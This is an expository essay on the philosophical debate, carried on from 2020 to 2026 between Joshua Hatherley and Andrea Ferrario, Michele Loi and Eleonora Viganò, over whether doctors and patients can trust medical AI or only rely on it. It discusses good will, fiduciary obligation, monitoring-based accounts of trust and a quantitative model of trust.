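# Can medical AI be trusted, or only relied on? Joshua Hatherley's exchange with Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò

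## Hatherley's case that medical AI can be relied on but not trusted

Medical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that supports or makes diagnoses, prognoses or treatment choices. Developers have trained it to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. Doctors and patients can rely on these programs, much as they rely on a thermometer, but philosophers have argued for years over whether anyone can also trust them. The question matters in practice because governments and companies have made "trustworthy AI" a stated goal, and because medicine depends on patients trusting the people who treat them.

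In March 2020 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* put online *Limits of trust in medical AI*, an article by Joshua Hatherley, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Monash University in Australia. Hatherley (2020) argued that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it, and that care that relies on it may end up with too little trust. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò (2020) replied in the same journal that November. In *Trust does not need to be human*, they held that to trust a medical AI is to rely on it with little monitoring. Hatherley reprinted the original article and answered its critics in *Data over dialogue* (2023), a doctoral thesis that went online in April 2025. In December 2025 Ferrario, writing alone, restated the monitoring account in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and admitted to finding it "somewhat disheartening"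 that the discussion was still going on.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on a person, a thing or a process is to act on the supposition that it will do something, a definition that Ferrario takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A sailor relies on the tide to peak at half past eight, and a hungry person relies on the microwave door to open. Reliance doesn't require the thing relied on to be aware of the person, or the person to have formed any belief about it, and people rely on many things without noticing. Nobody in the dispute denies that a doctor can rely on software in this sense, or that some software is more reliable than other software.

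Philosophers have mostly treated trust as reliance plus something else, but have disagreed about what that is. Hatherley illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with two cases. In one, a thief called Stan has watched a wealthy homeowner, Jane, leave her house at 9 a.m. and return at 7 p.m. every Monday for a month. He plans to burgle the house next Monday and is relying on Jane to keep to her routine. In the other, Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and his general practitioner, Dr Smith, has supported him through it for 15 years. When the pain becomes much worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will be able to relieve it somehow. Both men rely on someone, but it sounds odd to say that Stan trusts Jane in the way that Brendan trusts Dr Smith.

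Reliance and trust also differ when things go wrong. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an October 2026 paper on AI and clinical reasoning, compares a bridge with a colleague. A bridge that collapses has failed, but a colleague who lets someone down has betrayed them, because the colleague had made a commitment and could have kept it. If Jane stays at home on Monday with a cold, she ruins the burglary but does Stan no wrong. If Dr Smith cannot be bothered to examine Brendan, however, Brendan has grounds for complaint against her.

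The two cases differ in too many ways to show what separates trust from reliance. Stan means Jane harm, she has never heard of him, and his only evidence is her routine over a month of Mondays. Brendan has 15 years with a professional whose job is to help him. Medical AI is not much like either case. It has no history with the patient, but unlike Jane's routine, it exists to help patients. The intuition about Stan therefore cannot settle whether medical AI can be trusted, and Hatherley needs a theory of trust to do so.

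### What trust does in medicine

Before turning to theories of trust, Hatherley explains why trust matters in the clinic. Part of its value is intrinsic. Patients are sick and vulnerable, and have little choice but to put themselves in a doctor's care. This gives the doctor power over them, along with a fiduciary obligation to use that power for the patient and not for the doctor's own ends. On this view, trust is what makes the relationship special.

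Trust is also useful. Hatherley draws on a 2001 article by Mark Hall and colleagues, according to which patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment, and are more likely to feel that the doctor has cared for them properly. Hall and colleagues also speculate that trust may improve outcomes and strengthen placebo effects.

### When the software knows better

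Medical AI poses little threat to any of this if it remains a tool. Patients already rely on the accuracy of stethoscopes and blood pressure monitors while trusting the doctor who uses them and interprets the results. Hatherley's worry begins when software acquires epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose judgement others ought to defer to because of its greater knowledge.

Hatherley considers what follows if AI comes to outperform clinicians at diagnosis, prognosis and the selection of treatment. The physician Eric Cassell lists these among the clinician's four fundamental tasks, along with identifying causes. A doctor who knows that the software is better ought then to align their judgments with its outputs, as they would with the views of any better-informed expert. Hatherley takes this principle from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, and adds that some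 of the hoped-for benefits of AI depend on it. AI can hardly reduce human error in medicine if doctors overrule it whenever their intuitions differ.

Even people who expect doctors to keep their jobs tend to accept much of this. Hatherley calls them extensionists, in contrast to substitutionists, who think AI will make doctors obsolete. Two extensionists, the physicians Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol, predicted that humans would move to "tasks needing a human element". If diagnosis turns out not to be one of those tasks, the doctor's opinion about the illness will no longer count most.

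In 2020 the condition was partly a forecast. For evidence, Hatherley relied on a 2019 review by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues, which found that deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, already matched clinicians' accuracy on certain diagnostic tasks. He cautions readers about this finding in a footnote. The reviewers' search had returned 31,587 articles, of which only 14 compared AI and clinicians on the same data. Most articles returned by such a search are irrelevant, so the proportion matters less than the count, but 14 comparisons are still little evidence for a prediction about the future of medicine.

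The evidence is now far stronger for diagnosis. In October 2026, news outlets reported on a peer-reviewed study of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which works through a case step by step by simulating a panel of clinical experts. It solved 83% of complex cases, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the tests it chose had lower estimated costs. The study compared the system with generalists in a controlled simulation, so it doesn't show how the system would perform against specialists or on a ward.

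The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reported in August that doctors were still better at weighing treatment options. So among Cassell's tasks, Hatherley's condition now looks satisfied for diagnosis, under test conditions, but not yet for choosing a treatment. Doing better than doctors on tests also doesn't give AI authority in a clinic, and Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) didn't expect AI to take over healthcare soon.

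Hatherley infers that as doctors lose authority, patients will shift their trust from doctors to machines. Taken literally, this conflicts with the next step of his argument, that nobody can trust a machine. The charitable reading is that patients will shift their dependence. Brendan used to depend on Dr Smith's judgement about his pain, and now he depends on a program's output. That leaves open whether he can also trust the program as he trusted her.

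### Motives

Hatherley rejects the view that trust is only confidence that something will perform well, which would allow medical AI to be trusted. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has pointed out that, by this definition, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and there is nothing left to discuss. Hatherley's objection draws on several accounts of trust between people in which the trusted person's motives matter.

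Russell Hardin's account of trust is called encapsulated interest. It holds that one person trusts another when they believe that the other takes their interests into account, and does so because the interests belong to the person who trusts. Expecting the other to behave in a certain way is not enough. Hardin also considered machines, and wrote, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". This applied even to an automaton programmed to discover and serve Hardin's interests, though Hardin might come to rely on it heavily. The remark is important to Hatherley's argument because it covers a possibility that the case of Stan and Jane left out, that of a machine designed to help.

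For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, as distinct from reliance on their dependable habits, or on their fear or anger. Stan's case fits this distinction, because he counts on a habit. Baier also described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", a line that Ferrario quotes and that applies readily to patients. For Karen Jones, to trust someone is to be optimistic about her good will, and to expect with confidence that, when the need arises, she will be moved to act by the thought that one is counting on her. Brendan's confidence in Dr Smith looks like this, since he expects her to try something else if the first drug does nothing, and to do it because he is the one in pain.

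Medical AI fails all of these tests because it has no motivation of any kind. It therefore has no good will towards patients and no interests that could include theirs. Hatherley states this more than he argues for it, which was reasonable enough for the image classifiers of 2020.

It is more doubtful that trust between people always needs such motives. Ferrario collects counterexamples, including the philosopher Richard Holton's confidence trickster, who relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. This case does not refute Hatherley's argument, which only needs good will to be necessary for trust, because it shows at most that good will is not sufficient. Professional relationships are harder for the argument to explain. Colleagues often trust one another because of their competence and good record, with little regard to feelings. A patient who picks a surgeon purely on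 complication rates, and does not mind whether the surgeon likes them, would still ordinarily say that they trust the surgeon. But the patient does expect the surgeon to answer for the operation.

### Obligation and blame

The other half of Hatherley's argument rests on accounts that separate reliance from trust by the kind of expectation involved, for which the article cites Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen. Relying on someone means predicting that they will do something, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. Trust in this sense obliges the trusted person to do what they are trusted to do, or at least to make a genuine attempt.

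Being trusted does not always create an obligation. Someone who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth has made a mistake, because the friend lacks the skill, presumably does not want the job, and has no obligation to do it. Doctors at work, however, are obliged to carry out a task once a patient has entrusted them with it and let them know. Hatherley takes this to be what fiduciary obligation in medicine consists in.

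An AI cannot take on an obligation like that. On Hatherley's account, an agent is morally responsible for an action only if they deserve blame for failing to do it. If a program gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient dies avoidably, it would be misguided to blame the program. People would instead hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible, so trust in an AI creates a responsibility for "seemingly anyone but the AI system".

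This part of the argument doesn't depend on the part about motives. A reader who finds good will too sentimental a condition for trust among professionals may still accept that trust creates duties, and medical AI would still not qualify for trust. But if the supervising doctor remains answerable for a decision that followed the software, Hatherley faces the objection that the patient can still trust the doctor, in the full sense, to judge when to defer to the software. Hatherley could respond that a doctor with a duty to defer has little left to judge. How much is left depends on how far the software outperforms doctors, and in which tasks, so how serious the worry about trust is depends on the evidence on performance.

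### A deficit of trust, and a change of name

Both halves of Hatherley's case rest on the claim that an AI is not an agent. He compares AI to the sun. We can be supremely confident that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow, but we don't trust it to in any familiar sense. On this view, it is the same sort of mistake to talk of trusting an AI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an AI, unlike the sun, has makers whom people can hold responsible, but trusting those makers is not the same as trusting the AI.

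Hatherley concludes cautiously in the article that, to the extent that patients rely on AI instead of clinicians for important assessments and decisions, they "may be sacrificing opportunities for trusting relationships", and care risks a deficit of trust. The article has no data on how patients actually respond. Hatherley does not ask hospitals to keep AI out, but wants its benefits without the loss of trusting relationships. Hatherley puts the point more bluntly in the thesis, writing that the more clinicians rely on AI for their judgements and recommendations, the more their relationships with patients will be ones of mere reliance. Hatherley is arguing against Topol, who predicted that the greatest opportunity in medical AI was to restore "the human touch" between patients and doctors by relieving doctors of the pressures that now leave little room for it.

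Hatherley's claim is limited in two ways. First, it concerns only interpersonal trust. In a footnote, Hatherley sets aside social trust, the more general trust that people have in groups and institutions such as a hospital or the medical profession. This leaves out one obvious way a patient might come to accept a program's diagnosis, which is that a hospital they trust has chosen to use it. Second, Hatherley claims only that AI falls short under the "familiar" philosophical accounts of trust, which were developed for relations between people. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò later focused their criticism on this second limit.

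Hatherley also proposed that policymakers speak of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI", the phrase used in the 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. He considered the project valuable but called its name a conceptual misunderstanding, because he reserved the word trust for reciprocal relations between beings with agency. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, had made a similar complaint in a newspaper the year before Hatherley's article. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) defended the phrase against the charge that it is a category error in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. The objection had little effect on policymakers. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, finds that policymakers around the world still promote "trustworthy AI" as the foundation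 of their frameworks for governing the technology, and cites the 2019 European guidelines as an example.

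## The case by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò that trust need not be human

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's reply to Hatherley does not depend on medical AI having motives or duties. They read Hatherley as saying that if the motives that matter in trust between people must also be present when people deal with medical AI, then medical AI is not a proper object of trust. They object to the condition, writing that the choice to apply human trust to dealings with AI "begs the question against AI", meaning that it assumes what Hatherley set out to prove.

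Philosophers arrived at conditions for trust, such as good will, by thinking about friends, spouses and doctors. An AI fails these conditions because it is not human, however well it performs and however doctors treat it. If this objection is right, we learn very little about medical AI from the conclusion that nobody can trust it, because that conclusion follows from the choice of conditions.

Hatherley can say without circularity that AI falls short of the familiar accounts of trust, since Baier, Hardin and Jones wrote theirs long before the dispute began. But he also told policymakers that "trustworthy AI" is a conceptual misunderstanding, and that follows only if the familiar accounts cover every kind of trust. The charge of circularity doesn't show by itself that anyone can trust an AI. To show that, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò need another account of trust that still keeps it separate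 from reliance.

### Reliance with little monitoring

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò propose that a doctor who trusts a medical AI relies on it while doing little to monitor or control whatever makes it trustworthy. That might be accuracy in a program, and skill or motives in a person. Good will can therefore be a reason for trusting someone, but it isn't part of what trust is. A patient trusts Dr Smith when he relies on her without continuing to check that she means well, and a doctor trusts a program in the same way when she relies on it without continuing to check its accuracy. This kind of trust doesn't require the program to have any property that only humans have.

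The idea fits much of how we ordinarily talk about people. An employer who reads all of an employee's emails may rely on that employee completely, but would hardly claim to trust them. In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) quote a late essay by Baier, one of the philosophers Hatherley's case rests on, in which she wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". They concede that her earlier work did not treat this as essential to trust.

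Ferrario, Loi and Viganò define simple trust as a doctor's willingness to rely on a medical AI "without intentionally generating and/or processing further information" about its capabilities to achieve the goal at hand. The word "further" allows for what the doctor already knows. A doctor who read a validation study last year, and who accepts the program's output today without checking again, has simple trust in the program. Taken strictly, though, "without" would mean that a single glance at the evidence ends trust, while in their own summary they require only "little" monitoring. Loi and colleagues later dealt with this by treating trust as a matter of degree, which falls as people spend more time or money on monitoring.

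Ferrario, Loi and Viganò apply their account in particular to every case in which a doctor uses an AI's predictions to support a decision, so the one who trusts is the doctor. Hatherley was worried about what happens to patients' trust in doctors. Even if the monitoring account is right about Dr Smith and her software, Brendan may no longer have the relationship of trust he once had with her.

### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

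Simple trust comes from a fuller model that Ferrario, Loi and Viganò put online in *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019), five months before Hatherley's article. Their model covers trust between people as well as trust in machines, and their main example is a company launching a new product. They did not devise the model to defend medical AI.

The model begins with simple trust because this kind of trust requires the least from the person who trusts, not even a belief about the thing trusted. Small children trust their mothers without any idea of trustworthiness, and a tourist who doesn't speak the language may follow a stranger's hand gestures to the hotel.

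Ferrario and colleagues then define trustworthiness in terms of simple trust. Something is trustworthy, for a given person and purpose, if it has properties that are objective reasons for that person to rely on it without control. By control they mean generating or processing further information about its reliability. Reflective trust is the belief that something is trustworthy in this sense. The belief can be false, and its strength is the person's confidence in it. Paradigmatic trust combines simple and reflective trust. The person believes that the thing is trustworthy and is willing to rely on it without control. Ferrario and colleagues think this is what most people mean by trust.

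A person can also have reflective trust without simple trust. Two colleagues from countries that were once at war may each conclude, after working together, that the other is trustworthy, and still be unable to overcome their suspicion. The claim that such cases occur in real life is a psychological hypothesis, and the article offers no data to support it.

In this model, trust is always trust to do something in particular. Diana, a data scientist who helped to build the company's AI, has good grounds for believing that it makes reliable predictions, and stops testing it. She has no idea whether it will serve the company's wider business goals, but relies on it for those too, because it isn't her job to find out. She has paradigmatic trust in the AI for the predictions and only simple trust for the business goals. A doctor could likewise have well-founded trust in a program's reading of a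 scan and an unexamined trust that using the program is good for patients.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò deliberately leave moral expectations out of their model. In a footnote they consider an account, drawn from Philip Nickel's work, on which someone is trustworthy only if others have good reason to hold moral expectations of them. They write that current AI arguably cannot be morally obliged to do anything, so on that account nobody could reasonably regard it as trustworthy. Hatherley used almost the same premise to conclude that AI cannot be trusted, whereas Ferrario, Loi and Viganò think it shows the advantage of an account without moral conditions. The two sides therefore agree on the relevant facts about AI but differ over which concept of trust to apply.

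The reasons for simple trust are pragmatic, because trusting leaves the person better off, most often when checking takes a lot of time and effort. An ordinary user would have to study computer science and applied mathematics to examine an AI properly. The reasons for reflective trust are epistemic, meaning evidence that the AI has features that make it rational to rely on it without control. A doctor with paradigmatic trust may have reasons of both kinds.

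Oddly, a lack of alternatives can also make something trustworthy. A family deep in debt that desperately needs childcare may have good reason to trust a babysitter they know nothing about. Ferrario and colleagues call the babysitter relatively trustworthy, because a family with more money would have no such reason. A cheap and inaccurate AI can be trustworthy in the same way for a company that has to cut costs, and presumably for a clinic that has no specialist. The authors accept this and conclude that relative trustworthiness is not a meaningful moral goal. It is often better to give people other options, even if they then lose their reason to trust the AI.

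### Two doctors and one program

An invented example shows how the account separates trust from reliance. Two dermatologists, Dr Okafor and Dr Lind, use the same program to classify photographs of skin lesions. They follow its advice equally often, and their patients do equally well, but Dr Okafor spends ten minutes checking each output and Dr Lind spends one.

On the monitoring account, both doctors rely on the program, but Dr Lind trusts it more because Dr Lind is less disposed to check it. Nobody could discover this from their decisions or results, which are the same.

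The kind of trust depends on why Dr Lind checks so little. If she has cut back because she has good evidence that the program is accurate, she has paradigmatic trust. If she has formed no view of the program and is short of time, she has simple trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi consider a doctor who has read in a journal that a program performs well, and who would like to check it but isn't free to. The doctor's belief may be true and justified, but it isn't why the doctor monitors the program so little, so Ferrario and Loi do not count the case as fully warranted trust.

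Dr Okafor may think as highly of the program as Dr Lind does, in which case she has reflective trust without simple trust. Ferrario and Loi sort doctors by belief and monitoring, and describe a typical doctor for each combination.

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy** | Paradigmatic trust: a trained doctor who has used the AI many times and knows its error patterns | Reflective trust only: a careful doctor who goes on checking |
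| **No such belief, or an unfounded one** | Simple trust, or unfounded paradigmatic trust: an enthusiast won over by an easy interface | Very little trust or none: a sceptic who started the job a few days ago |

The careful doctor does not quite fit the earlier definitions. Ferrario and Loi say that this doctor believes the AI is trustworthy, but only under supervision. In the 2019 article, however, "trustworthy" means worth relying on without supervision, so a doctor who thinks the AI needs supervision does not believe it is trustworthy. The 2022 paper mostly uses "trustworthy" to mean "reliable", which makes the careful doctor easier to describe but weakens the link between trustworthiness and monitoring that the original model depended on.

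### Whether doctors should trust it

On this account, doctors trust medical AI if they are willing to rely on it without much checking, so a careless doctor can trust a bad program. Ferrario and Loi set a much higher bar for when doctors should trust it. The doctor must believe that the AI is trustworthy and have good grounds for the belief. The AI's actual trustworthiness must cause the belief, so that the doctor hasn't just been lucky. The belief must in turn lead the doctor to monitor the AI less, and that reduction must be justified. The enthusiast in the table doesn't meet this standard even if the program is excellent, because an easy interface is not evidence of accuracy.

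Ferrario and Loi argue that seeing the reasons for a diagnosis mostly does not give a doctor more reason to trust the AI itself, although many researchers have hoped that explainability would help doctors meet such a standard. Explainability methods give users information about how a model works or why it produced a particular output, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the output most.

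One of their reasons is that developers can measure how often the AI is right by testing it, not by explaining its outputs, and they can do so even if no one can explain the results. It would be a mistake to treat an explainable model that has passed tests on limited data as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded on far more numerous and varied cases. Explanations may help developers find and fix faults, but developers still have to test the repaired model to know whether it has improved.

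Their other main reason follows from what they mean by trust. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the AI. The explanation may well help the doctor catch an error, but only because the doctor has checked more and so, on this account, trusted less. Monitoring also includes work that an explanation doesn't replace, such as discussing a result with colleagues or looking for bias in the training data. An explanation alone therefore doesn't justify a doctor's decision to stop monitoring.

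An earlier version of the paper was more pessimistic about medical AI. *The Meaning of “Explainability Fosters Trust in AI”* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarised it as arguing that medical AI faced so many problems, starting with robustness, that doctors had no real justification for relaxing their monitoring, except perhaps in some very simple uses. The published version puts less weight on this argument and allows that a doctor who has tested a system against known cases, or worked with it long enough to learn where it goes wrong, may be justified in checking it less.

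But such evidence can go out of date. Developers retrain many systems on new data, so the program a doctor tested in January may give a different answer for the same patient in June. Ferrario and colleagues had already suggested that a program is arguably less trustworthy if it keeps learning, unless someone controls the learning well enough.

### Trusting the doctor and the AI together

Ferrario and Loi think explanations are more useful when it is the patient who trusts. Patients usually receive a diagnosis from a doctor who has used an AI, rather than from an AI alone, and they can ask whether the doctor and the AI are reliable together. Ferrario and Loi call this pair the AI-user dyad.

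Ferrario, Loi and Viganò write that "we must trust AI users not to trust AI completely". They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule it because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors with the same experience. An explainability method then shows that the AI based its answer largely on pixels far from the lesion. The dermatologist judges these very unlikely to have anything to do with cancer, and rejects the AI's answer. If doctors can catch errors this way, the doctor and AI together will be more reliable than the AI alone, and patients will have better reason to trust the pair.

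This means a doctor's judgement matters again for Hatherley's patients. It also conflicts with the principle that a doctor should defer to a source known to be more accurate. Ferrario and Loi need the doctor to be able to tell when the more accurate source is wrong, and they do not say whether the dermatologist in their example was right. They acknowledge that large sets of test data on particular doctors working with AI are not yet available, and offer explainability as a substitute. The value of explainability depends on how well doctors spot an AI's mistakes, and they cite the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who doubts that doctors can do this.

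## Whether trust without monitoring differs from mere reliance

Hatherley answered Ferrario, Loi and Viganò in his 2023 thesis. He argued that a doctor who stops checking a program is still only relying on it, so their account of trust describes only reliance. He also defended his decision to start from trust between people against their charge that it begged the question.

### Starting from trust between people

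Hatherley's defence uses prototype theory, which holds that people categorise a new case by comparing it with a concept's best examples, and that the case belongs to the concept to the degree that it resembles them. Hatherley cites a 1981 study by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who found that people classified scenarios as lies according to how similar they seemed to typical lies. Deceiving a spouse about one's whereabouts is a typical lie when done to have an affair, but a less typical one when done to organise the spouse's surprise birthday party.

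Hatherley thinks the best examples of trust are relations between romantic partners, friends and colleagues, and that trust in animals, institutions and objects is less central. Deciding whether doctors can trust medical AI therefore means comparing their relation to it with trust between people. This comparison leaves the answer open, because people can extend a concept to new cases, as the philosopher Mark Johnson has argued. Hatherley would not extend trust to medical AI, because he thinks it has too little in common with the best examples and "reliance" already describes what doctors do with it.

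Hatherley's appeal to prototype theory is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it weakens his conclusion. In 2020 he argued that AI lacks things that trust requires, such as good will or the capacity to take on obligations. Prototype theory replaces requirements with degrees of resemblance to a typical case. It supports the claim that a doctor's relation to a program is a poor example of trust, much as the birthday deception is a poor example of a lie. To conclude that nobody can trust a program, Hatherley would have to say how much resemblance is enough. He also cites no study of trust like Coleman and Kay's study of lying. Such a study might not help him, since he denies elsewhere in the thesis that everyday usage settles what trust means.

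Ferrario objects to starting from human trust for a different reason. Philosophers have never agreed on what trust between people is, so no single account has a special claim to be the starting point for AI. Prototype theory partly answers this objection, because people can agree on examples without agreeing on a definition. But the examples don't favour Hatherley as clearly as he suggests. Friends and colleagues who trust one another bear each other good will, but they also let each other act unsupervised, so Ferrario, Loi and Viganò can use the same examples to support their own account.

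### Betrayal

Hatherley mainly objects that the monitoring account leaves out betrayal. Baier wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not merely disappointed". Richard Holton explained this with what he called the participant stance, in which we treat another as someone to resent, blame or thank rather than as a thing to predict. The philosopher Peter Strawson had called responses such as resentment and indignation "reactive attitudes". Holton held that trusting someone means relying on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through.

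Dr Lind, the dermatologist who spends only a minute checking each output, might be furious with her program if it missed a melanoma. On Hatherley's view, she would have no reason to feel betrayed by it, however little she had checked its outputs.

But Holton's account doesn't quite give Hatherley this result, because it defines trust by the attitude of the person who trusts, and people can take that attitude towards things that don't deserve it. A patient who has confided in a chatbot for months may well feel betrayed when it gives dangerous advice, and on Holton's account that patient trusted it. Hatherley needs to add that the patient was mistaken to feel betrayed, and his grounds for this are the ones he gave in 2020. So the appeal to betrayal adds less to his original argument than it first seems to.

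Readiness to feel betrayed also isn't enough for trust. Suppose a woman pays a detective to follow her husband every day. She has planned her life on the assumption that he is faithful, and she would feel betrayed if he had an affair. Few people would say that she trusts him, because she isn't willing to leave him unwatched. The monitoring account explains this case, but Holton's doesn't.

Ferrario can also offer an explanation of betrayal. In the 2025 article, motives and ethics help describe how and why people trust, but they don't define trust. On that view, someone who relied on another person's good will without checking feels betrayed if it turns out to be missing, while someone who relied on a program's accuracy in the same way would be angry or disappointed if it proved inaccurate. Both people trusted, and their feelings differ because they were counting on different things.

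### Why monitoring?

Hatherley complains that Ferrario, Loi and Viganò give no reason to separate trust from reliance by the amount of monitoring, except that doing so lets them conclude that doctors can trust AI. This is a fairly reasonable criticism of their response, which was only two pages long, but a less convincing criticism of the view itself, which they had published before Hatherley's article appeared.

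Other writers had linked trust to reduced monitoring without aiming to defend medical AI. Baier, whose work Hatherley draws on for the point about betrayal, did so in her late essay. Loi and colleagues collect further examples. The economist Partha Dasgupta held that trust comes before one can monitor what others do, and the philosopher Carolyn McLeod mentions people who refuse to monitor others out of respect for them. Arnon Keren, another philosopher, argued in 2014 that reasons for trusting someone are also reasons against monitoring them, whereas reasons for merely relying on them are not.

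Game theory offers another kind of support. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models players who meet repeatedly and whose payoffs fall when they monitor each other. Players with a trusting strategy monitor a partner at first and, once they trust the partner, check only occasionally. This strategy succeeded in competition with players who always cooperate, always defect, copy their partner's last move, or build up trust in order to exploit it. This suggests that relaxing one's checks after a good record is a distinct and useful way to behave. It can't show that this behaviour is what "trust" means, because that is an assumption of the model.

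### Trust as a quantity

Loi and colleagues treat trust as a quantity, and give two axioms for it:

- For a given level of perceived reliability, the more a person monitors, the less they trust.
- For a given amount of monitoring, the higher the stakes, the more they trust.

"Stakes" has an unusual meaning here. It is the net benefit that a person expects from relying on someone. If success would bring a gain G and failure a loss L, and the person who plans to spend m on monitoring puts the probability of success at p(m), then the stakes are

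S(m) = p(m) × G − (1 − p(m)) × L

Loi and colleagues hold G and L fixed when they compare levels of trust. With the same amount of monitoring, the stakes can then rise only if the person becomes more confident of success.

To turn the axioms into a number, they set trust (t) at 1 when there is no monitoring, and assume that it falls as monitoring increases:

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)

Each extra dollar of monitoring therefore reduces trust less when the stakes are high. Trust also falls more slowly when the constant q, which must be greater than 1, is higher.

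Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose staff are starting a project that would earn the company $150,000 if it succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. Claire thinks success is 60% likely if she leaves the team alone, and 86% likely if she spends $65,000 on supervision. She chooses to supervise, which makes the stakes $115,000. With q set at 2, her trust is 55% of full trust. She is confident the project will succeed, but much of her confidence comes from the supervision.

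The 55% figure depends a good deal on q. As q approaches 1, the same answers from Claire give about 43%. Loi and colleagues propose estimating q by asking Claire how much she would trust the team at very low levels of monitoring, so their measure of trust depends partly on people's own reports of how much they trust.

The formula also gives full trust whenever monitoring is zero and the stakes are positive. If Claire planned no supervision, her trust would be 100% whether she thought success 60% likely or only 41% likely. With $65,000 of supervision, the difference in confidence would matter, and the more doubtful Claire would have a trust level of about 23%. But a doctor who has no time to check a program, and who thinks it barely better than nothing, would count as trusting it fully. In this case Hatherley seems right that the account doesn't distinguish trusting something from merely relying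 on it.

### Putting reliance first

In his 2025 article, Ferrario stops looking for an extra factor that turns reliance into trust. He treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of it that comes in degrees, an idea he traces to the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. He cites Hatherley's 2020 article but not the thesis, so he doesn't reply directly to the arguments about prototypes and betrayal.

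Ferrario starts from the idea that people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, which means following the AI when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. They also want it to be efficient and based on what the system can do. In his example, Bob, a lung doctor, uses an AI to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and his reliance on it is appropriate. But he checks the system's documentation against the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort. Ferrario concludes that they trust the AI more than Bob does, and that trust measures how efficient appropriate reliance is.

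Bob can't skip the checks his hospital requires, but he can still come to trust the system more, without checking it less, as he becomes more confident in it. Time spent on the special interface lowers his trust today, though what he learns from it may justify fewer checks later.

High trust can still be inefficient. Ferrario accepts that people sometimes trust something highly without good reason. A doctor who accepts every output without reading it may trust the AI a great deal, but if many of the outputs are wrong, the doctor is wasting effort and harming patients. High trust is a sign of efficiency only when the reliance is already appropriate, and doctors usually can't tell at the time whether it is, because they don't yet know the correct diagnosis.

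Ferrario concedes a lot to Hatherley in the article. He calls reliance "the key relation of interest" and trust in AI a derived concept, and suggests that trust in AI may have to "pass the torch to reliance". Their practical advice is now similar too. Hatherley had asked policymakers to talk about reliability instead of trustworthiness, and Ferrario wants researchers to study when people rely on AI appropriately.

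Ferrario still holds that people can trust AI. On the new account, reliance always comes with some degree of trust, just as a moving car always has some speed. The two remain distinct, because two doctors can rely on a program equally while trusting it to different degrees. Ferrario also keeps the term "trustworthy AI" for systems whose capabilities give people reasons to rely on them with a high level of trust. But the account rules out "mere" reliance, meaning reliance without any trust. Hatherley could fairly answer that this removes the distinction he was asking about.

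Ferrario expects some philosophers to keep modelling trust in AI on trust between people, especially now that chatbots are so persuasive and humanlike, and doesn't claim to have an answer everyone will accept. Ferrario also acknowledges that the theory needs a better account of how people form the probabilities that go into the stakes, and that nobody has yet tested the mathematical model systematically.

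### The burglar and the sunrise

Hatherley tests the 2020 definition on his example of a burglar, Stan, who decides he has seen enough and stops gathering evidence about what Jane does on Mondays. Under the definition, Stan now has simple trust in Jane, because he relies on her without seeking further information. Hatherley thinks this is plainly false, because Stan is only predicting what Jane will do.

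Neither Loi and colleagues nor Ferrario discusses this case, but their definitions imply different answers. Loi and colleagues count something as reliance only if the parties share a goal. They use this condition to exclude Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular habits, since Kant had no intention of helping anyone set a clock. Jane has no intention of helping Stan either, so he doesn't rely on her in their sense and therefore can't trust her. The condition also rules out trusting the sun to rise, since the sun has no goals.

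But if sharing a goal means intending to achieve it, a medical AI doesn't share the doctor's goal, and under this condition the doctor can't even rely on it. Loi and colleagues want their theory to cover machines, so they would presumably have to say that a program shares a goal if its makers designed it to achieve that goal. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026), which builds on other work by Ferrario, contains the similar idea that an AI is worthy of trust if it upholds commitments tied to its intended functioning. This would admit a diagnostic program and exclude the sun, but it would also seem to admit a microwave oven. Hatherley would say that any commitments belong to the manufacturer.

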